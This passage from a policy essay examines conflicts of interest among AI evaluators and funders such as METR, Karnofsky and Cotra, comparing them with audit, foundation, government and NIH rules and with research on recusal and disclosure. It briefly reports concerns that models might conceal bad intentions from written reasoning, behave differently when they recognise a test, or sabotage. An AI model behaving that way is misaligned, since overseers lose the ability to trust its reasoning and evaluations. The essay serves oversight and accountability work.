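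More recent statements about evaluators who work inside labs mainly concern ties between organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. Its conditions are that labs should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any reward depend on its findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions while employing the husband of the lab's president.

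Labs have set conditions too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Read narrowly, this does not cover shares in a spouse's name. That reading would make little sense in California, where a couple may own such shares jointly.

### Auditors

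Auditors have the most detailed rules about relatives. American companies that sell shares to the public must have an independent firm audit their accounts. The general test of independence in the SEC's Regulation S-X is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The SEC also lists situations in which an auditor automatically fails this test.

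An audit firm is not independent if an auditor's spouse, "spousal equivalent" or dependant directly owns even a single share in the client. An auditor's brother or sister may own shares, as long as the holding does not exceed 5% of the company or give control of it.

The SEC applies the same employment rule to an auditor's siblings, parents and adult children as to a spouse. None of them may hold a post at the audit client with influence over its financial statements, such as chief executive, president or board member. Jobs without that influence, such as work in the canteen, are allowed.

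This distinction fits how family ties affect judgement. A husband profits from his wife's shares in a way that her brother normally doesn't, but either might hesitate to sign a report that could end her career. But the SEC leaves in-laws off both lists, so an auditor's brother-in-law could run the client without automatically breaking these rules. The firm would then have to rely on the general test.

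The rules on relatives apply to the people who carry out the audit, everyone who supervises them up to the firm's chief executive, and certain other partners and managers. A junior auditor in another city can be married to the client's president if neither the auditor nor the auditor's office is involved in the audit. The firm could not do the audit if its chief executive were married to the client's president.

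If a relative's shares or post would breach the rules on auditor independence, disclosing it is not enough. Before the work begins, the firm has to take the person off the audit, or the relative has to sell the shares or leave the post. Auditors must also write to the client's audit committee describing any relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence, but investors don't normally see that letter.

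### Private foundations

In 1969, Congress restricted dealings between private foundations and their insiders to stop rich families from taking a tax deduction for gifts to a foundation and then using the foundation for their own benefit. Insiders include large donors, directors, officers and anyone with similar powers.

The law also covers insiders' spouses, ancestors, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the spouses of those descendants. It does not cover siblings. A foundation therefore cannot buy a building from its founder's daughter, even at half the market price, but this law would let it buy one from the founder's brother. The foundation may pay an insider or relative a reasonable salary for work it needs.

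An insider who breaks the rules must undo the transaction and pay a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year it lasts. If the insider refuses to undo it, the tax rises to 200%. Foundations have to report self-dealing on their annual tax returns, which are public.

These penalties are severe, but they are aimed at people who take money out of a foundation. A grant to an ordinary charity that employs an insider's relative is normally legal if it isn't a disguised payment to the relative. The law offers little protection against a grantmaker who sincerely but wrongly favours a wife's employer.

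### Government officials

Federal officials can go to prison for working on a matter in which their spouse has a financial interest. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially", including by giving advice, in a matter that would directly affect that interest. The maximum sentence is one year, or five if the official acted wilfully.

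The ban also covers the interests of an official's minor children, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and any employer with whom the official is negotiating for a job. It does not cover siblings' interests. Congress evidently thought that a possible job could affect judgement much as shares do. If the METR evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example, who was in job talks with Anthropic, had worked for the government, they would have had to stay out of the assessment or obtain a waiver.

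Officials can comply by recusing themselves or selling the interest. Their agency can grant a written waiver in advance if it finds the interest too small to affect their work, and the public can request copies of waivers. Regulations also exempt modest holdings in listed companies. Senior officials must publish their household's main assets, including their spouse's.

Under separate ethics regulations, an official should normally stay out of a specific case that involves their spouse's employer, a member of their household or a relative they are close to, if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the official to take part if the need for their involvement outweighs that concern. Breaking this rule is a disciplinary matter, not a crime.

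Some agencies have stricter rules because of what they inspect. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the idea of placing evaluators inside AI labs borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants. The commission bars many of its employees, and their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in the nuclear companies on a list it maintains. Labs and evaluators that use this model could also adopt that rule.

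### Peer reviewers and researchers

Research funders face a problem closer to Open Philanthropy's, because the specialists they need to judge proposals often know the applicants. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, conflict-of-interest rules cover a reviewer's close relatives, defined as parents, siblings, children, and spouse or domestic partner. They also cover any colleague, mentor or student with whom the reviewer has worked closely in the past three years.

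If any of these people could gain directly from a proposal, or could receive more than $10,000 a year from the institution that submitted it, the reviewer has a conflict and must stay out of that review. The same applies to any other interest likely to bias the reviewer. The NIH can waive this rule if it has no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to compromise that advice. It publishes the names of its reviewers but not their recusals.

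Universities add rules for the researchers who receive the money. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) covers spouses, domestic partners and dependent children. It treats any equity in a private company as significant. Equity in a listed company whose business relates to the researcher's work is significant above $100,000, or above $5,000 if the company sponsors the research.

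Researchers generally have 90 days to disclose a new interest. If the interest creates a conflict, they must eliminate the conflict or agree to a written plan for managing it. They cannot begin the affected work until a committee and the vice president for research have approved the plan. They must also tell the students and staff on the project. MIT bars researchers from supervising family members, even indirectly, and from arguing for a family member's promotion.

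Open Philanthropy's published procedure left open who reviews a conflict of interest when the usual reviewer is the one who has it. MIT has a sensible rule for this. A department head normally signs a researcher's plan, but if the researcher is the department head, the dean has to sign it as well. The chief executive of a grantmaker could similarly take conflicts to the board or the donors.

### How the rules compare

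| Rule | Relatives who count | What triggers it | What follows | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, policy summary | Not specified | A conflict of interest | Mitigation where possible | Unmitigated conflicts, in the report |
| Apollo Research, published norms | Not specified | A financial interest in the company under evaluation | Recusal | No commitment to publish |
| Apart Research | Romantic and sexual partners | A partner in a manager's reporting line, or any relationship that creates a conflict | Disclosure to designated contacts; recusal in some cases | No commitment to publish |
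| AEF-1 | No specific question covers a sibling's shares | A potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | Disclosure | What the evaluator discloses |
| US auditors | Spouse or equivalent and dependants; for senior jobs and very large holdings, also parents, siblings and adult children | Any direct shareholding in the client, or a senior post there | The firm removes the person, the relative gives up the interest, or the firm cannot do the audit | Usually nothing; the client's audit committee learns of relevant ties |
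| US private foundations | Spouse, ancestors, descendants and descendants' spouses; not siblings | Most financial dealings with an insider or relative | Reversal and heavy taxes | Self-dealing, on the tax return |
| US officials | Spouse and minor children; for loyalty, also household members and close relatives | A financial interest, or a specific case involving a relative or a spouse's employer | Recusal, sale or permission; prosecution for breaking the criminal ban | Waivers on request; senior officials' household assets |
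| NIH peer reviewers | Parents, siblings, children, spouse or partner; also recent close colleagues | Any direct gain from a proposal, over $10,000 a year from the applicant, or another likely source of bias | Recusal, unless the NIH grants a waiver | Reviewers' names, but not recusals |
| MIT researchers | Spouse or domestic partner and dependent children | Any private equity, or listed equity above a threshold | Elimination or a management plan | Varies with the funder; students and staff on the project learn of the conflict |

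The established rules all specify which relatives they cover, but METR's summary and Apollo's norms do not. METR does promise to publish unmitigated conflicts, while auditors normally report theirs only to the client. However, the SEC investigates auditors who break the rules, and AI evaluators have no such regulator.

The audit rules are the strictest of these for a marriage, because disclosing the tie does not allow a firm to keep a conflicted person on the audit. Foundation law is the mildest for the cases here, because it hardly affects grants to organisations where relatives work.

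### Karnofsky in 2017

When Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI, foundation law applied to whatever part of the money came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The grant does not appear to have broken that law. OpenAI was a charity, and Daniela Amodei had no job there. Her brother was Karnofsky's future brother-in-law, but the law would not have counted him as a relative even after the wedding.

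The audit rules did not apply to funders, so they serve only as a comparison. Their lists of relatives would not have covered Karnofsky's tie to OpenAI either. His fiancée may have counted as a spousal equivalent, but she held no shares or post at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei would have been an in-law at most. An audit firm in the same position could still have failed the general test, because a reasonable outsider might have doubted Karnofsky's impartiality when he lived with two OpenAI employees.

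Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would have been the automatic breach under audit rules, because a firm cannot audit a company if one of its partners or professional staff is a director there. The seat was part of Open Philanthropy's deal with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI, which is a legitimate aim for a funder but hard to combine with the detachment expected of an auditor.

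The NIH's rules, also included only for comparison, would have addressed the family's position more effectively, though through work ties rather than family ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while they were employed by OpenAI. If Karnofsky had worked closely with either of them in the previous three years, and that person's OpenAI salary was more than $10,000, the rules would have required Karnofsky to leave the decision to others.

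### Karnofsky in 2023

By 2023 Karnofsky's wife was president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Foundation law still did not restrict his work on safety standards, because no foundation money was going to her. Even a grant to Anthropic would not automatically have been self-dealing. If Karnofsky had counted as an insider of the foundation, his wife would have counted too, but a company counts only if insiders and their relatives together hold more than 35% of its votes, and Dario Amodei's votes would not have been included in that total.

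Under the audit rules, by contrast, either her shares or her post would have been enough to bar Karnofsky from any assessment of Anthropic. Her promise to donate 80% of the equity would have made no difference, since she still owned it. While he was co-chief executive responsible for AI, delegating an assessment to a subordinate would not have solved the problem, because he would still have been in the chain of command. Open Philanthropy would have had to move the subordinate and the decision out of his part of the organisation.

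The ban that binds federal officials would have affected Karnofsky most in practice. It covers policies aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies as well as individual cases, so it would very probably cover rules for the handful of labs that build the most capable models. An official with his family interests could not have spent months advising on such rules without selling the shares or obtaining a waiver. He could not have sold the shares alone, and a waiver would have been hard to justify for a holding of that size. Disclosing the marriage at the start of meetings, as Karnofsky habitually did, would not have been a defence.

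Karnofsky's work on these standards resembled a government official's, in a field where governments had left much of the rule-making to private organisations. He was not an official and broke no law by doing it. The public therefore had less protection than if a government agency had drafted the same standards.

### Cotra at METR

METR's own policy is the main rule that binds Cotra. Neither foundation law nor the criminal ban applies to her, because she works for a charity that raises money from many donors. The audit rules do not apply either, because METR does not audit financial accounts.

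The criminal ban probably does apply to her husband if he does his one day a week of government work as a federal employee rather than as a contractor. Because Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, he may not take part in government decisions that would directly affect its finances. His recusal from evaluations of OpenAI would therefore be a legal duty as well as a promise. He should normally also stay out of specific government matters to which METR is a party, such as a contract, because METR employs his wife.

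If METR followed the audit rules, Christiano's board seat would bar Cotra from its assessment of OpenAI, whether or not he owns shares. The SEC counts a parent organisation as part of the client, so a seat on the foundation's board would count. METR could still do the assessment if she neither took part in it nor supervised it. The seat would not have affected METR's May 2026 report on four labs, because Christiano joined the board that September. If he owned OpenAI shares at the time of the report, she would have had to stay out of it too.

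The audit rules would still let Cotra assess OpenAI's competitors. Bak-Coleman cites a stricter rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. When their panels write treatment guidelines, a member with a tie to a drug's competitor can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under such a rule, Cotra could discuss METR's findings on Google but not vote on them.

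### Is the field too small for audit rules?

A large accounting firm has tens of thousands of auditors, who use common accounting standards to decide what to look for. If one of them marries a client's president, another can take over within days. AI evaluation has few specialists and no settled methods, so the choice of evaluator can affect the results.

Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, argues that labs' safety cases increasingly depend on details of how they train their models and design their safeguards. To assess them, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report supports this argument, because it made a criticism that few outsiders could have made from experience. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that its model could not replace a junior researcher. METR doubted that the employees could judge this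 accurately, partly because its own experiments had shown how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work.

People with such rare skills often work in the same few cities and meet through work, so there are probably many couples among them. If every evaluator married to someone at a lab had to leave, evaluations might become more independent but less able to find a dangerous flaw. A strict rule can also punish someone for a spouse's decision. Cotra had been at METR for months when Christiano joined OpenAI's board, and under the audit rules she would then have lost one of METR's most important assignments.

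The rule on chief executives would be especially disruptive. If the head of METR married a senior executive at a lab, METR could no longer assess that lab. Another member of the AI Evaluator Forum could take over, but it might have ties of its own. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across the forum's members, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Small evaluators would also find it hard to give up work. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many are already vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate, and losing a contract would leave them more dependent on the remaining ones.

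These are good reasons not to copy every audit rule, but much weaker reasons to keep a wife on the assessment of her husband's company. The audit rules usually only require someone else to do one job. METR has enough technical staff to replace one person on one assessment. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of employees, as an evaluator. Accenture may lack METR's experience with dangerous capabilities, but it surely has employees with no relatives at Anthropic.

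METR's history suggests that a small evaluator can manage with stricter rules than it first expects. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees, except senior decision-makers, if those donations made up less than half its funding. She was raising money at the time to compete with the labs' rapidly rising salaries. METR now refuses all donations from lab employees and has still been able to hire.

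When an expert is irreplaceable, the NIH's waiver is a better model than an informal exception. Someone other than the expert has to decide that no practical alternative exists and that the conflict is not serious enough to compromise the advice. An AI evaluator could use the same test and, unlike the NIH, routinely publish the result. If it granted waivers for most of its assessments, readers would see that it was not really trying to find alternatives. A shortage of experts does not justify keeping conflicts secret, because disclosing a conflict does not remove anyone from a project.

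Labs have their own reason to accept stricter rules. In the White House accord of September 2026, they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the word "auditor" reassures people largely because of what it means in finance. *Independent Evaluations*, a report by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and technology policy, describes independence as foundational to auditing in other fields. An investor who reads that an independent firm has audited a bank can assume that the lead auditor is not married to one of the bank's directors. Readers of an AI evaluation will probably assume the same about the evaluator and the lab, but no law currently ensures that they are right.

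## Whether personal ties change judgements: the evidence

Rules in other fields are based on the assumption that people judge their relatives and friends too kindly. Researchers have tested this mostly on weaker ties than marriage, such as having trained with someone or working on the same subject. They have few judgements between spouses to study, because grant agencies and audit firms generally keep spouses from judging each other's work. The research is still relevant to AI because it tests recusal and disclosure, the two remedies that funders and evaluators of AI labs rely on most.

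### Recusal on Swedish grant panels

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council received 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Two scientists, Wennerås and Wold, asked for the reviewers' scores because they wanted to know why women so rarely won the fellowships. The council refused, but a court ordered it to release the scores under Swedish freedom of information law. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined whether anything besides scientific output affected the scores.

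Five reviewers on a committee rated each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, methods and relevance. The council recorded any tie between an applicant and a committee member, and did not let that member score the applicant. About one in eight applicants had such a tie.

Wennerås and Wold compared applicants of the same sex with similar publication records, and adjusted for factors such as field and committee. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher on competence, although that member took no part in scoring them. The difference was about a tenth of the average score, which was about 2.3.

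They also expressed the bonus in publications, counting one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 1 (a measure of how often its articles are cited) as one point. An applicant without a tie needed 67 more points than one with a tie to get the same score, and the average applicant had only 40 points in total. The bonus is so large on this measure partly because the reviewers gave publications little weight. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 105 points, because only about 14 applicants had a tie.

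The most likely explanation is that reviewers were generous to people connected with a colleague, perhaps without being asked by that colleague. But the connected applicants may also have been better in ways that publication counts don't capture. They had stronger records on average than the other applicants, and someone who trained with a committee member may have been trained very well. Two other measures of output gave bonuses of 0.20 and 0.23 points, so the result does not depend on the choice of measure, but neither rules out the possibility that these applicants were better.

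About a decade later, other researchers repeated the analysis on new applications to the same council, with better adjustments for differences between fields and committees. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage, of about 15%. The sex difference had reversed, with women scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. After the first study, the council got a new board that had to report to the government every year on gender equality. The bias that the council had to report on disappeared while the other persisted, though this doesn't prove that the reporting removed the bias against women.

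These results suggest that recusal alone does not prevent favouritism. The Swedish reviewers favoured people connected with a colleague of equal rank, and Open Philanthropy's staff would have had more reason to favour people connected with Karnofsky, their boss. The same problem arises at an evaluator, where staff know whose husband sits on which board. Recusal works better if the decision goes to people who don't work with the person who stepped aside, such as a funder's donors or another evaluator.

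### Reviewers who know the field

Barring everyone with a tie also has a drawback, which Li (2017) measured at the NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. An earlier draft (Li, 2013) describes data on almost 100,000 grant applications and the committees that reviewed them.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations and also deserve more grants, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting whom equal numbers of committee members had cited. Some of these applicants had been cited by more permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Any advantage those applicants had probably came from the permanent members' influence.

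According to the draft, each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised her chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if her application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. So the reviewers were biased towards their own fields.

They were also better judges of work in those fields. To measure quality, Li counted later citations to the research that applicants had proposed, including research they published without the grant. Quality affected the outcome considerably more when a close reviewer was on the committee. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The published paper cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

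A model in the draft shows how a biased reviewer can still be useful. Suppose a committee wants to fund an application only if its quality is above U, the value of spending the money on something else. A neutral reviewer recommends the application if he expects its quality to exceed U. A reviewer from the same field gets a personal benefit, B, if the application succeeds, so he recommends it if he expects its quality to exceed U − B. He will recommend some projects that fall slightly short, but he can estimate quality more accurately. As long as B is small, the committee gains by listening to him. Once B passes a certain level, he would recommend so many bad projects that the committee should ignore him, however much he knows.

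People who favour a relaxed approach to conflicts of interest in a field as small as AI safety could fairly cite Li's results. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be both expert and independent, and Li's results suggest that it will often have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

But the results apply to small values of B. A scientist who wants more money for his speciality has a mild interest in the outcome. Karnofsky had a much stronger interest in 2023, when his wife ran one lab and owned equity in two. The NIH also requires reviewers to stay out when a close relative stands to gain, so Li mostly measured the ties that remain after the strongest have been excluded. The study supports letting former colleagues of a lab's staff evaluate the lab, but gives very little support for letting the husband of one of its leaders evaluate it.

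Someone with a personal tie could still share what they know by answering factual questions in writing while somebody else scores the work. Li told the American Economic Association that separating information from conflicts of interest is hard, and the Swedish results suggest that the scorer might still be too kind. A critical second opinion could help. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, then saw other people's scores and could revise their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. A sceptic with no ties might therefore influence a panel of friends by more than their single vote.

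### Disclosure and the jars of coins

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one Karnofsky used most. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, in which it made advice worse.

The experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Others acted as advisers. They could examine the jar closely, knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

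The researchers paid one group of advisers according to how accurate the estimators' estimates were. They gave the other two groups a conflict of interest by paying them more when the estimate was too high. In one of these two groups, the researchers told estimators how their adviser was paid, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate |
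|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $0.82 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated, and those whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by less than $2.50 more than when they didn't know of the conflict. Estimators made larger errors and earned less with disclosure than without it. In the last three rounds, participants learned the true values afterwards, but there was no sign that experience helped.

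Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also make advisers feel that they have been fair and are free to push harder, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in their 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and found that each could lead advisers to give more biased advice.

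Other experiments have found that disclosure can reduce people's trust in advice but increase the pressure they feel to follow it. This seems particularly relevant to meetings that Karnofsky opened by disclosing his marriage. Someone hoping for a grant from Open Philanthropy could hardly have told him that they would give his advice less weight because of the marriage.

The coin experiment differs from Karnofsky's case in ways that limit how directly it applies. Its advisers were anonymous students who would never have to defend their suggestions, whereas Karnofsky wrote under his own name for readers who argued back. The advisers also knew that they were misleading people. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. They think it works best in experiments that make it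 unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, so these experiments make disclosure look better than it is. In their view, a doctor with a conflict usually believes her own advice. A funder married to a lab's president probably does too, which makes it hard for listeners to know what to correct for.

The experiment also measured only how disclosure affected the person receiving the advice. Publishing a conflict lets third parties object, as Ofer and Sol3:2 did when Karnofsky disclosed his wife's equity, and he gave more information in response. Students whose conflicts were kept secret still did not give honest advice. The estimators did best when their advisers had no conflict, which is a reason to prefer recusal or divestment to disclosure or silence.

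### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Nobody has run comparable experiments on AI evaluators. The closest thing to evidence is what evaluators publish about companies their staff have ties to. METR is the best case because it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and because Karnofsky, who works on the policy behind those reports, used to advise METR.

| Published | Subject | Did METR accept Anthropic's conclusion? | Main criticism |
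|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, the risk was low | The models might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, the risk was very low | Several supporting claims were weak, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, because of evidence from outside the report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
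| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Yes, the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a persistent evaluator got a lab to revise its report. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model penalised in training for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

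An early version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the others. METR had wanted to interview employees privately to see whether their accounts matched the company's, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model.

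The May 2026 review was harsher. METR wrote that, on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. In summarising its staff survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

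METR reviewed both the original report and Anthropic's planned changes, and it advised readers to use the review of the original. It had done the same in March. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the second review, after the company had corrected its mistakes.

In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making this research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"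 would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. This disagreement is more serious, because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it early.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew more attention. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

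This estimate is weaker evidence of independence than the criticism in May. It alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but investors might like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast, and METR published it two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic's chief executive had also been warning about the acceleration since September. Anthropic had no similar reason to welcome the May criticism that its risk report did not support its conclusion.

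### What the criticism rules out

An evaluator is captured if it serves the interests of the company it is supposed to check. METR's reviews show that complete capture is very unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against a mild bias, because a mildly biased evaluator would also criticise bad arguments and miscounted surveys.

Suppose an independent evaluator would publish significant criticism in nine out of ten reviews, a mildly biased one in seven, and a captured one in only one. Four critical reviews in a row would then be 6,561 times as likely from the independent evaluator as from the captured one, but less than three times as likely as from the mildly biased one. These figures are invented, and four reviews of the same company by the same organisation are not really separate tests. But with any plausible figures, critical reviews would be much stronger evidence against capture than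 against mild bias.

A mild bias would be more likely to affect the final verdict than the list of criticisms. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all four reviews in the table. The risk may well have been low each time, in which case an evaluator with no ties would have reached the same conclusion. However, evidence about catastrophic risk is so incomplete that the evaluator has to decide whether several significant weaknesses justify disagreeing. Affection for the people at a company could easily influence that decision without the evaluator noticing.

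Readers also see only the reviews that are published. Anthropic reviewed the October 2025 text under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that this was to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. A year later, three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic had the right to veto in full. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

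An unused veto can still affect what people write. Staff who know a company can block months of work may soften a sentence before the company sees it, leaving the company nothing to remove. If Anthropic had ever blocked a review, the public might not know the review existed.

METR has been unusually frank about such pressures. The four labs in its Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. Readers would not have known if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn.

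METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A careful scientist also leaves out claims she cannot defend. METR did not say whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard. If they didn't, the report could be too favourable overall even if every sentence in it were accurate. The lack of comparisons between companies makes this hard to detect, because the simplest sign of favouritism would be METR judging one company more gently than another for the same weakness.

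METR stands by its conclusions despite these admissions, and its terms have improved. In November Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on evidence they could not see. News organisations encouraged this trust. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group".

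Cotra has herself argued against leaving so much to trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to take control. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Her argument also applies to conflicts of interest, because an evaluator's marriage matters much less if outsiders can check the evidence.

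These reviews all come from one organisation, METR, so they cannot show how much harsher or milder they would have been without the family tie. METR also depends on the companies for access, which may be a larger source of bias. The May review does show that an old connection with Karnofsky did not prevent criticism. He led the policy in which Anthropic promised regular risk reports, and METR found one of the first reports inadequate.

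### A test that could detect the bias

Finding out whether personal ties change judgements would require comparing how people with and without such ties judge the same material. A university or another body outside the field could run this comparison.

The organisers would first collect each evaluator's ties in confidence, from marriages to old friendships. They would then write several realistic risk reports about invented models and label each copy with a randomly chosen lab's name, so one evaluator might read a report as Anthropic's while another read the same text as Google's. Each evaluator would score the reports privately, before any discussion, from 0 for plainly unsafe to 10 for plainly safe. The organisers would include other questions to hide the test's purpose, because people who know they are being tested for favouritism will try to avoid it.

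Comparing the scores that evaluators give to a relative's lab and to other labs would not be enough, since a lab may simply have a good reputation. The organisers would have to subtract the same difference among evaluators who have no ties:

effect of the tie = (tied evaluators' score for the relative's lab − their score for other labs) − (untied evaluators' score for the same lab − their score for other labs)

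Suppose that evaluators with a relative at Anthropic gave reports an average score of 6.9 when they carried Anthropic's name and 6.1 when the same reports carried other names, while evaluators without ties gave 6.3 and 6.0. The first group would have favoured Anthropic by 0.8 points and the second by 0.3, so the effect of the tie would be 0.5 points. A negative effect would mean that people were harder on their relatives' labs than evaluators without ties were.

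The main obstacle is that there are too few couples. Suppose the gap between an evaluator's two scores typically varied by about one point from person to person. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of half a point, the organisers would need about 30 evaluators with ties, which is more than METR's entire technical staff, and many more without ties. They would therefore have to include siblings, close friends and former colleagues, and check whether the bias grew as the tie became closer. If it did, that would be fairly good evidence about marriage, even with few married people in the sample.

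Another version of the experiment would not need couples. The organisers could take a group of evaluators with no ties to the lab, tell half of them that a respected colleague had stepped aside from assessing it because her husband worked there, and tell the other half only that she was busy. If the first half gave the lab better scores, they would be favouring a colleague's connection, as the Swedish reviewers apparently did, and recusal within a single organisation would not be enough to prevent bias.

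Nobody's fortune or marriage depends on an invented report, so evaluators could supplement such reports with evidence from real assessments. Before each team discussion, every member could write down a verdict and forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as whether outsiders will get past a particular safeguard. A third party would keep these sealed, along with the first draft of the report and a list of everyone's ties.

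After enough assessments, the organisers could separate knowledge from bias much as Li did. An evaluator who has learned a lot about a lab from his wife should be better than his colleagues at predicting which safeguards will fail. If he is biased in her favour, he will underestimate how often they fail. Both could be true of the same person, and his organisation would then have good reason to keep asking him questions but let a colleague write the verdict.

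The drafts would help reveal selective omission, the bias that is hardest to see. An outsider could compare them with the published reports, count the unflattering claims the evaluator had dropped for each company, and check whether it had also dropped flattering claims that were equally uncertain. Funders could keep similar records of the grants they turned down. Wennerås and Wold got their data because a Swedish court treated a public council's scores as public documents. METR and Coefficient Giving are private organisations, so researchers would need their consent to do the same work on them.
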